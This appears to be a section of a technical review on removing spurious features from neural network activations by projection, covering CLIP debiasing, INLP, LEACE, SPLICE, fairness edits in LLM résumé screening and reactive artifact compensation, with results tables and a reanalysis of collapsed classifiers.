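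A VGG16 network trained to predict gender reached 94.02% accuracy on Adience, a collection of everyday face photographs, and used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Anders and colleagues estimated the collar direction from hand-picked photographs of men. At layer 10, adding the direction raised the mean probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, and projecting it out then lowered the probability to 0.40, well below its original value. They suggest that the network relied heavily on collars, or that the direction also contained other features common among men in the dataset, such as uncovered ears.

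This experiment also counted how predictions changed after the projection.

| Layer 10 | Errors that became correct | Correct predictions that became errors |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Women | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Because the network was right 94% of the time, the small percentages on the right apply to many more photographs, and overall accuracy fell. If men and women had the same error rate, accuracy would have risen by about 0.1 points for men and fallen by about 0.7 for women. The correction was supposed to help women by stopping the network from mistaking those with collars for men. In the heatmaps for women, the relevance of the collar didn't reliably fall and sometimes rose, and the collar detector responded to a pearl necklace and to long hair. The direction came only from photographs of men and did not transfer well to women.

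### Directions from text

An image-text model lets one estimate the artifact direction without any images. CLIP, the best-known example, has one network for images and one for text. Training on captioned pictures gives an image and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. To classify a bird, one embeds "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird" and picks the class whose embedding has the larger inner product with the image's. Because text and images share an embedding space, the embedding of a phrase such as "water background" can serve as an estimate of the artifact direction.

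Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, put the embeddings of such phrases into the columns of a matrix A and project them out of the class vectors:

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

This is the formula for several artifacts, with the anchor set to zero. P₀ is symmetric, so applying it to the class vectors gives the same inner products as applying it to the images. Leaving out the anchor drops a constant from each class score, which can shift the threshold between the classes.

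They also propose a calibrated version, because a few phrases may describe a feature badly. It uses pairs of prompts that should mean the same once the feature is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", with embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ. The calibrated matrix P stays close to P₀ while making each pair similar:

minimise ‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/n) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

Here n is the number of pairs and λ sets the weight of the second term. The solution first shrinks the directions in which the pairs differ, most strongly those with the largest differences, and then applies P₀.

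Chuang and colleagues tested both versions with two CLIP models on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where gender was the shortcut. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Model and dataset | No edit | Projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6 / 77.3 | 48.1 / 83.6 | 74.0 / 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9 / 82.3 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 82.2 / 84.4 |
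| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3 / 84.4 | 61.4 / 86.4 | 68.8 / 84.5 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8 / 87.6 | 71.1 / 87.0 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

Plain projection helped on Waterbirds and did harm on CelebA, while the calibrated version improved the worst group in all four cases. (The pair 61.4 / 86.4 occurs twice, so one of those entries may be a copying error.)

The choice of columns may explain part of the harm. Removing the embeddings of both "male" and "female" prompts removes everything they have in common as well as the difference between them, which is gender. In CelebA, the class vectors had cosines of 0.77 to 0.85 with these prompts. Projecting out a single prompt that has a cosine of 0.85 with a class vector removes 72% of that vector's squared length.

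*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) uses differences between embeddings instead. Its method, RoboShot, prompts a language model for the spurious differences between the classes. If the output is "water background" and "land background", v is the difference between the embeddings of those two phrases, scaled to length one. RoboShot projects v out of the image's embedding, then doubles the component along directions that the language model lists as valid, such as beak length.

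Their worked example shows why v need not be exact. A landbird over water has the embedding 0.7 water + 0.3 landbird, where "land" is the negative of "water" and "waterbird" the negative of "landbird". The waterbird class vector is 0.4 water + 0.6 waterbird, and the landbird class vector is its opposite. The image scores 0.1 for waterbird and −0.1 for landbird, so the classifier wrongly predicts waterbird. Projecting out an imperfect v, 0.9 water + 0.1 landbird, leaves about −0.02 water + 0.22 landbird. The scores become −0.14 for waterbird and 0.14 for landbird, which corrects the prediction, although the projection also removes about a quarter of the valid landbird evidence.

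The projection alone raised worst-group accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32 from 27.9% to 50.4% on Waterbirds and from 72.7% to 81.5% on CelebA. Strengthening the valid directions as well gave 54.4% on Waterbirds and 80.5% on CelebA, so most of the gain came from the projection. With ALIGN, another image-text model, the full method lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%.

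The wording of the descriptions also matters a great deal. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 54.4% with descriptions from ChatGPT, but only 32.4% to 39.9% with those from three other language models. For the unedited CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 45.3% and Adila and colleagues report 27.3%, a gap as large as many of the gains. The two papers may have used different class prompts or test images. A text direction is also only a guess at how the feature shifts image embeddings, and checking it against the actual shift would require images again.

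*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) proposes using the same operation to correct models that describe pictures in words and sometimes mention things that aren't there. It finds the main directions in which the text embeddings vary and removes them from the image embedding, after subtracting the mean text embedding. This is the same formula as for several artifacts, with the mean text embedding as the anchor.

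## Projections that provably remove all linear information

After a projection, the activations may still indicate whether an image contains the artifact. Researchers who study bias in language models call the same operation concept erasure and have worked out exactly when an edit leaves no information about the concept that a linear classifier could use.

### Linear guardedness

Activations linearly guard the artifact label q (1 with the artifact, 0 without) if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor b + wᵀa of q from the activations a has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. If 30% of the images contain the artifact, for example, the best constant guess under the usual logistic loss is a probability of 0.3, and a linear classifier trained on guarded activations learns to output 0.3 for every image.

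The definition covers every linear classifier, including one trained after the edit. This matters because removing a filter CAV always stops the classifier it came from from detecting the concept, but may leave a lot of information that a new one could use.

Guardedness concerns average loss, so some linear rules can still be more accurate than guessing. Suppose a unit is 0 on artifact samples and either −1 or 1, equally often, on clean ones. The unit guards q because its average is zero in both groups, yet the rule "clean if the unit is above 0.5" is right for 75% of a balanced set. Guardedness also does not limit nonlinear classifiers, and the upper network is nonlinear unless the edit comes right before the final layer.

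### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a loop called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Remove the component of the activations along the classifier's weight vector.
3. Repeat with the new activations until a fresh classifier does no better than guessing.

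For a concept with two values, each round removes one more dimension. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the information.

The earlier example, with activations (q + n, n), shows how the loop can remove too much. The first classifier is the filter (1, −1), and projecting it out leaves (q/2 + n, q/2 + n). A second classifier can add the two units to get q + 2n, a noisy but usable estimate of q. Removing (1, 1) as well sets both units to zero, which erases n along with the artifact. Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) would have guarded q in one round and kept n in the second unit.

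INLP can remove a very large subspace. In one test on BERT, a 2018 language model with 768 activations per word, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech. A linear classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always choosing the most common one. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that every round also shortens the activation vectors, eventually to zero. Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that INLP damages useful features that are perpendicular to the concept.

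*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the group means. Both guarded gender in word embeddings about equally well, and the single projection changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on a test of biased word associations, but most of its effects appeared after gender was already guarded. This suggests that they came from general disturbance of the embeddings, not from removing subtler traces of gender.

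### The LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every unit has zero covariance with the concept's label. For an artifact, this holds exactly when the mean activations with and without it are equal.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing every prediction with the average prediction for its group can't increase the expected value of a convex loss. If the two groups have equal means, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same for both, so the replacement is a constant guess that does at least as well as the predictor.

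For the other half, suppose that a constant guess is optimal under the logistic loss. The guess must be p, the share of artifact samples, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero there. This gradient is E[(p − q)a], which equals −Cov(a, q), so the covariance is zero.

A linear edit Pa + b changes the covariance c = Cov(a, q) to Pc, so it guards the artifact if and only if P maps c to zero. The edit therefore has to remove only one direction, which is the pattern CAV. INLP takes many rounds because it removes filters, and it guards the artifact only once their span contains c.

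### The smallest edit that guards

Many edits map c to zero. The ones discussed here all subtract a multiple of c, and they differ in how they measure the amount to subtract:

a′ = a − c · hᵀ(a − μ) / (hᵀc)

Here μ is the mean of the activations, and h is a vector of weights. Setting h = c gives an ordinary orthogonal projection. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) sets h = Σ⁻¹c, which is the least-squares filter. The filter determines how much to subtract, and the pattern determines the direction. (Belrose and colleagues give a more general formula for concepts with many values, which reduces to this one for a single artifact.)

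In the example, the filter recovers q exactly, so LEACE subtracts only q's deviation from its average from the first unit and leaves n in both units. The orthogonal projection also removes n from the first unit. Belrose and colleagues use an equivalent example in which q and n are each −1 or 1. The orthogonal projection changes the activations by a mean squared distance of 2, and LEACE changes them by 1.

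LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change of any linear edit that guards the concept. P-ClArC also makes the smallest possible change, but under the stricter condition that every input has the same component along v. Guardedness requires only that inputs with and without the artifact have the same average, so LEACE can keep variation along v that is unrelated to the artifact.

The proof treats each unit separately. Let f = Σ⁻¹c and let s = fᵀ(a − μ) be the filter's output. For any weights u, the covariance of uᵀa with s is uᵀΣf = uᵀc, which is also the covariance of uᵀa with q. A linear combination of units is therefore uncorrelated with the artifact exactly when it is uncorrelated with s. The closest such combination to unit i is aᵢ − cᵢs/(fᵀc), which removes the part of aᵢ that is linearly predictable from s. Doing this for every unit gives the LEACE formula. Because each unit is approximated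 as closely as possible, the edit is optimal for any weighting of the units.

None of this guarantees a small change in the class scores. Belrose and colleagues measured the effect by removing gender from BERT's last-layer activations, which a linear classifier used to predict people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in the share of a profession's members classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction. Guardedness equalises men's and women's average scores across all biographies but not within each profession, so the refitted classifier could still treat male and female nurses differently.

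The LEACE paper also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so the edits were fitted in order, each on activations already changed by the earlier edits. For LLaMA 7B (2023), the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL (spectral attribute removal), an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. Some increase is natural because grammar helps to predict text, but the gap between the two methods suggests that SAL did more unintended damage. SAL also has no anchor, which may account for part of the gap.

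### Directions estimated within one class

P-ClArC with a pattern CAV is the case h = c, with the clean mean replacing μ. This replacement only adds a constant, which doesn't affect covariance, so P-ClArC perfectly guards the artifact on the images used to estimate the pattern. A filter CAV generally doesn't guarantee this.

The guarantee holds only approximately on new images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. Linear classifiers then scored an area under the curve of exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the edit and about 0.54 to 0.55 on photographs of other people.

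A more important gap arises because the examples for a CAV should normally come from a single class. With two classes, the overall covariance has three parts:

c = (1 − π)c₀ + πc₁ + π(1 − π)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Let π be the share of images in class 1. For classes 0 and 1, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances with the artifact within each class, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of artifact samples, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean activations. A pattern from class 0 removes only c₀, so it guards the artifact within that class but not necessarily within class 1 or across both classes together.

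Guarding the artifact across both classes isn't a good goal. He and colleagues prove that an edit can't guard it both overall and within each class if the artifact is associated with the class and the edited activations retain linear evidence for the class. In the formula, if c, c₀ and c₁ are all zero, the last term must also be zero, so either the artifact is equally common in both classes or the class means are identical.

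In the band-aid archive, a perfect malignancy score (1 for malignant, 0 for benign) would average 0 on images with a band-aid and about 0.2 on the others. Guardedness over the whole archive requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups, so no linear score can be perfect.

Overall guardedness can reverse the shortcut. Suppose one unit equals q and another equals the class y, both take values −1 or 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The overall pattern is then (1, 0.5). Any edit that removes only this direction leaves a multiple of y − 0.5q, which is 0.5 for a sick patient with the artifact and 1.5 for one without it, so the artifact becomes evidence against the disease. The pattern from a single class is (1, 0), and projecting it out leaves y unchanged.

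He et al. found this reversal in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The class was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the artifact was the chest tube doctors use to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. They edited the output of RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, then trained a new linear classifier to detect pneumothorax. The table gives the area under the curve, the probability that a random image with pneumothorax scores higher than a random one without. The last two rows use only healthy images without a tube as the comparison and follow from differences the paper reports.

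| Images with pneumothorax | No edit | LEACE | Class-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, against all healthy images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| With a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

Without an edit, the classifier detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones, as expected if it relied on the tube. After LEACE, treated cases were much harder to detect than untreated ones. The class-conditional version, which removes c₀ and c₁ but keeps the third term, roughly halved the original difference without reversing it.

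However, neither edit improved the detection of untreated cases, the ones a doctor most needs to find. He and colleagues tested both edits to hide patients' treatment history from people who receive the data, not to correct a shortcut. The class-conditional version also needs images from every group, and only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax were available to estimate one of its two directions. On CelebA, where most of the attribute pairs were only weakly associated, the class-conditional version's advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant overall.

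### Protecting evidence for the class

Two other methods use the class label to decide what to keep. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) estimates two perpendicular subspaces together, one for the unwanted concept and one for the task, and projects out only the first.

In one experiment they increased the association between concept and task from 0.5 to 0.9. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell from 80.8% to 68.4%, while that of joint estimation fell only from 81.5% to 80.3%. At 0.9, joint estimation lost about five points in the two groups where concept and task agreed and gained about twelve in the two where they didn't. However, the edit no longer guarantees guardedness. Like the penalty of Erogullari and colleagues, it also assumes that the two concepts have perpendicular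 directions, which needn't be true.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep guardedness and add a second condition. Their projection, SPLICE, must map c to zero and leave d = Cov(a, y), the covariance with the class label, unchanged. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it makes the smallest mean squared change. For one artifact and two classes, this again amounts to choosing h in the formula above:

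h = Σ⁻¹(c − λd), with λ chosen so that hᵀd = 0

SPLICE therefore measures the artifact with a filter whose output is uncorrelated with the class. No such filter exists if c and d are parallel.

The choice of h matters only if the upper network stays fixed or is refitted with a penalty on its weights. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that if a linear layer is refitted without a penalty, all projections that remove the same subspace lead to identical predictions, because an invertible linear map connects their outputs. SPLICE can't recover information that LEACE removes, and only keeps the remaining information in a form the existing classifier can use.

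In the two-unit example, LEACE leaves (0, y − 0.5q), and SPLICE leaves (2/3, 4/3) times y − 0.5q. SPLICE restores the original covariance with the class by amplifying the remaining signal, but the artifact still counts as evidence against the disease.

The main test with a fixed upper network had Llama models from 2023 and 2024 continue sentences about people in various jobs. Each job had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The edits removed the stereotype score from the last layer, and SPLICE also protected the factual score. Each cell gives the factor by which a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", followed by the same factor for the factual score. A value of 1 means no effect.

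| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.71 | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.20 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.81 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 19.02 | 0.87 / 3.50 | 0.88 / 7.68 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three edits removed the stereotype's effect and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept the most factual information in every model, but it raised the factual effect by more than half in the Llama 2 models and lowered it by 29% in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance doesn't ensure that the network uses the information in the same way. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where its second condition can force large changes to the activations.

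### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied a similar projection to language models that screen job applicants. The models read real résumés from IT workers and decided whether to offer an interview. Karvonen and Marks changed only the names and pronouns, and measured bias as the resulting difference in interview rates.

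Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple prompts. When the prompt also described a real company or a very selective hiring process, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

Their edit estimates the directions for race and gender from a separate set of synthetic prompts. For each attribute, it takes the difference between the two groups' mean activations, divides each unit by its standard deviation, and scales the result to length one. At every layer and every word, it then resets the component along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups, since neither group is the "clean" one. Setting the component to zero instead made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

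The LEACE theorem doesn't cover this edit, because dividing by the standard deviations rotates the direction away from the difference between the means. Removing the rotated direction generally leaves some of that difference behind. The evidence for the edit is therefore purely experimental, but fairly strong. In four open models, the bias fell below 2.5 points in every setting and typically below 1. The edit also worked when the résumé gave no name and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although the directions came from prompts without such clues.

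Karvonen and Marks measured the side effects of the edit with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and with the average share of candidates that each model accepted. The last two columns give that share before and after the edit, first with simple prompts and then with realistic ones.

| Model | Change in MMLU (points) | Accepted, simple prompts | Accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
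| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

They attribute the shifts under realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's level adds 6 points to the average, or 12 if race and gender each had such a gap. The edit must also have made the model more lenient towards candidates in general, which a measure of the difference between groups can't detect.

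## Correcting only the inputs that need it

P-ClArC changes every input, including those that never contained the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues proposed a version called reactive class artifact compensation (R-ClArC), which first selects which artifacts, if any, to suppress in a given input.

In the example of the network that relies on hurdles, projecting the hurdle direction out of every photograph would stop the network from treating hurdles as evidence for "horse". But the hurdle direction overlaps with the stripe direction, so the edit would also weaken the stripes in pictures of zebras, which the network might then mistake for horses. R-ClArC would correct the picture of a horse at a hurdle and leave the pictures of zebras unchanged.

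### Choosing what to suppress

R-ClArC first runs the network on input x as usual. A function r(x) then returns the set of artifacts to suppress. If the set is empty, R-ClArC keeps the original prediction. Otherwise, it projects out the directions of the selected artifacts and runs the upper network again on the result.

Bareeva and colleagues tested two ways of defining r(x), separately and together:

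- **Class condition:** each artifact has a list of classes that it accompanies in the training data, and r(x) includes the artifact if the predicted class is on its list. For hurdles, the list would contain only "horse".
- **Artifact condition:** each artifact has its own detector, and r(x) includes the artifact if the detector finds it in the input.
- **Combined condition:** r(x) includes the artifact only if both conditions hold.

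The earlier example with two units shows what each condition protects. The artifact direction was (1, 0), its clean average was 0.5, and the classifier predicted "benign" when the sum of the two activations was positive. Suppose the class condition links band-aids to "benign", and the detector reports a band-aid when the first activation is above 2.

| Lesion | Activations | No edit | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition |
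|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, band-aid | (3.5, −2) | Benign (wrong) | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant |
| Malignant, clean | (−0.5, −0.2) | Malignant | Benign (wrong) | Malignant | Malignant |
| Benign, clean | (1.5, −1) | Benign | Malignant (wrong) | Malignant (wrong) | Benign |

The class condition needs no detector, but it protects only clean inputs that the network assigns to other classes. The artifact condition can protect all clean inputs if the detector is accurate. The combined condition edits the fewest inputs, so it is the safest for clean inputs and the most likely to miss an artifact.

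Bareeva and colleagues also list three finer conditions for applying a correction, which they did not test. The model could suppress an artifact only when an attribution method shows that the prediction relied on it. Inputs could be grouped by how the network arrives at its predictions, with corrections applied only in groups that someone has marked as undesirable. Or an expert could look at the heatmap and other explanations and decide whether to correct the prediction.

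The second pass takes little compute in these experiments. The layers before the edit produce the same activations both times, so only the layers after it have to run again, and Bareeva and colleagues placed the edit after the last convolutional layer. Their detectors read the activations of that same layer, so the artifact condition could be checked before the upper network runs. A condition based on relevance would take more compute because it requires a backward pass for each input. Unlike P-ClArC, these versions cannot be folded into the weights of the next layer.

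### Tests on rendered birds and skin lesions

Bareeva and colleagues tested R-ClArC with ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. They projected out the pattern CAVs from generated image pairs and used linear SVMs as detectors.

In the two-class backdoor version of FunnyBirds, the green box made the network predict class 1. In the ten-class shortcut version, half of the training images in class 0 contained between one and ten of the background objects. Bareeva and colleagues made the birds in classes 0 to 3 differ only in their beaks, so that the network would be more likely to use the background objects. They also made sure that the class could not be inferred from the total number of background objects.

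For ISIC2019, the class condition linked band-aids and skin markers to "melanocytic nevus" (an ordinary mole), and skin markers and reflections to "benign keratosis". Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then artifact accuracy, as percentages.

| Data and network | No edit | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, ResNet18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
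| Backdoor, VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| Backdoor, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
| Ten shortcuts, ResNet18 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 3.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 |
| Ten shortcuts, VGG16 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 87.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
| Ten shortcuts, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 |
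| ISIC2019, ResNet18 | 83.3 / 80.4 | 61.0 / 80.4 | 83.3 / 80.4 | 83.0 / 82.1 | 83.0 / 80.4 |
| ISIC2019, VGG16 | 79.5 / 78.6 | 63.8 / 76.8 | 78.2 / 78.6 | 79.2 / 82.1 | 79.2 / 83.9 |
| ISIC2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 83.9 | 51.5 / 60.7 | 78.6 / 58.9 | 83.5 / 60.7 | 84.4 / 58.9 |

P-ClArC clearly reduced accuracy on clean samples in all nine rows, often drastically, while the combined condition never reduced it by more than 3.2 points. In the first row, the combined condition seems to have removed the backdoor almost completely, raising artifact accuracy from 12.1% to 97.0%. It is much less certain whether R-ClArC repaired the networks.

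### Networks that give the same answer to everything

In several rows, P-ClArC appears to have made the network give the same answer for every input. Bareeva and colleagues don't report this, but it follows from arithmetic on their results.

The backdoor test set contains 100 birds of each class. The accuracies fit a split in which 33 birds of class 0 have a green box and the other 167 are clean. A network that always predicts class 0 would correctly classify 67 of the 167 clean birds (40.1%) and all of the birds with a box. One that always predicts class 1 would correctly classify the other 100 clean birds (59.9%) and none of the birds with a box. These accuracies exactly match P-ClArC's results for ResNet18 and VGG16.

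The F1 scores also match those of a classifier that always gives the same answer. F1 for a class is twice the number of inputs correctly assigned to it, divided by the sum of the number assigned to it and the number that belong to it. Always answering "class 0" gives 2 × 67 / (167 + 67) = 57.3% for class 0 and zero for class 1. The average is 28.6%, the score that Bareeva and colleagues report for ResNet18. Always answering "class 1" gives an average of 37.5%, their score for VGG16.

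If the projected ResNet18 always answers "class 0", the combined condition, which has the best result in the table, just answers "class 0" whenever the network predicts class 1 and the detector finds a green box. This gets 32 of the 33 birds with a box right because all 33 belong to class 0. It would probably misclassify a class 1 bird next to a green box, but the test set seems to contain none. The 97.0% therefore shows that the detector works, but not that the network can recognise the bird once the box's influence is gone.

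In VGG16, the same collapse made the class condition useless. This condition applies the edit only to images that the network assigns to class 1, and the projected network assigns them to class 1 again. The scores under the class and combined conditions are therefore identical to those without an edit, and the backdoor still works. The artifact condition reduced the number of correctly classified birds with a box from nine to one, because it applied the edit to those images too. EfficientNet-B0 did not collapse on the backdoor data, but no version of the edit repaired it.

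The data with ten shortcuts can't show a repair. The percentages are consistent with 66 test images with artifacts, all from class 0, so relying on the artifacts leads to the right answer. P-ClArC again appears to have made ResNet18 predict class 0 for every image and EfficientNet-B0 predict another class for every image, and VGG16 predicted nearly the same class throughout. Bareeva and colleagues show that VGG16's clean accuracy fell as they suppressed more artifacts. The combined condition prevented most of this damage, but in EfficientNet-B0 it reduced the number of correctly classified images with artifacts from 64 to 1.

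EfficientNet-B0 also collapsed to predicting a single class on ISIC2019. If a model gives the same answer for every image and is right for 51.5% of them, its F1 score is 2 × 0.515 / 1.515 = 68.0% for that class and zero for the other seven. The average is 8.5%, which matches the reported value. The predicted class is presumably "nevus", the largest one.

The combined condition restored clean accuracy to 84.4%, but artifact accuracy fell from 83.9% to 58.9%. These percentages fit a set of 56 artifact images, which would mean that correct answers fell from 47 to 33. Under the artifact condition, accuracy and F1 on these images were the same as under P-ClArC, and they also match what a constant answer would score. If the network is giving a constant answer, the correction makes it answer "nevus" whenever it detects an artifact, which is roughly the shortcut that the correction was supposed to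 remove. The network would then classify a melanoma with a band-aid next to it as benign.

The corrections worked better in the other two networks. In VGG16, the combined condition raised artifact accuracy from 78.6% to 83.9%, a difference of only three images.

### Artifact relevance

The edits look more successful in the heatmaps than in the predictions. Each cell gives artifact relevance in per cent without an edit, with P-ClArC, and with the combined condition. The last row comes from a version of the ISIC2019 test set with a reflection pasted into every image.

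| Data | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 28.6 → 17.9 → 18.4 | 22.7 → 11.8 → 11.3 | 37.0 → 24.8 → 24.9 |
| Ten shortcuts | 5.2 → 3.8 → 3.8 | 5.2 → 4.5 → 4.4 | 4.0 → 3.5 → 3.5 |
| ISIC2019 | 9.1 → 8.2 → 8.6 | 18.3 → 15.1 → 17.2 | 11.2 → 9.9 → 9.5 |
| ISIC2019, pasted reflections | 23.9 → 19.0 → 21.9 | 46.3 → 21.1 → 38.7 | 22.2 → 19.4 → 17.7 |

For the backdoored VGG16, the combined condition halved artifact relevance without changing accuracy on clean or artifact images. Relevance did not come close to zero in any of the cases, which Bareeva and colleagues take as a sign that suppressing one direction may not be enough.

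### When every image contains the artifact

The experiment on the test set with pasted reflections is their fairest, because the artifact appears in every class. Each cell gives accuracy, then average F1, both in per cent.

| Network | No edit | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.1 / 50.2 | 45.1 / 14.4 | 59.5 / 52.4 | 46.2 / 43.8 | 50.3 / 50.2 |
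| VGG16 | 20.1 / 17.7 | 56.8 / 24.3 | 47.7 / 32.1 | 27.6 / 15.4 | 27.4 / 20.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 / 57.1 | 51.7 / 8.5 | 65.7 / 53.0 | 59.8 / 45.1 | 63.0 / 56.3 |

The class condition seems to be the best choice here, though it raised both accuracy and F1 in only two of the three networks. In VGG16, P-ClArC, which corrects every input, had the highest accuracy, as one would expect with no clean images to protect. But its 56.8% is only five points above the 51.7% that a constant answer appears to get in the last row, and the class condition had the better F1 score. In the other two networks, the class condition was the most accurate, and P-ClArC was worse than no edit.

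The artifact condition performed poorly, probably because the detectors missed many of the reflections. In VGG16, it achieved about a fifth of P-ClArC's gain in accuracy and just under a third of its reduction in artifact relevance. Yet the reflection detector for VGG16 was 93.4% accurate on held-out images. Across all networks and artifacts, detector accuracy ranged from 88.6% to 100%.

These figures are less impressive than they look. There were up to five clean samples for each artifact sample, so a detector that labeled every sample clean could have been 83.3% accurate. The detectors also learned from real reflections, which may differ from pasted ones.

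A missed artifact leaves the shortcut fully active, while a false alarm exposes a clean image to the same damage as P-ClArC. For EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC2019, if false alarms occur at random among clean images, the fall from 85.3% to 83.5% under the artifact condition corresponds to false alarms on about 5% of them. The average loss is small, but false alarms may be concentrated among patients with pale skin, because pale skin and white patches also raise the activations along the reflection direction.

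### A later test on medical data

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), by members of the same research group, gives stronger evidence for conditional projection because its tests avoid the main weakness of the bird experiments. It adds an artifact to part of one class in each training set, then tests the model with the artifact inserted into images from all classes.

The artifacts were a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, in ISIC2019; a timestamp in HyperKvasir (images from inside the digestive tract); and increased brightness in CheXpert (chest X-rays). The reactive version corrects an input only if it meets a condition, for example, if a detector finds the artifact in it. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then artifact accuracy, in per cent. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

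| Network and data | No edit | P-ClArC | Reactive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 85 / 25 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 |
| VGG16, HyperKvasir | 97 / 67 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 |
| VGG16, CheXpert | 83 / 53 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| ResNet50, ISIC2019 | 87 / 28 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 |
| ResNet50, HyperKvasir | 97 / 62 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
| ResNet50, CheXpert | 81 / 44 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 |
| ViT, ISIC2019 | 81 / 27 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 |
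| ViT, HyperKvasir | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 |
| ViT, CheXpert | 80 / 25 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 |

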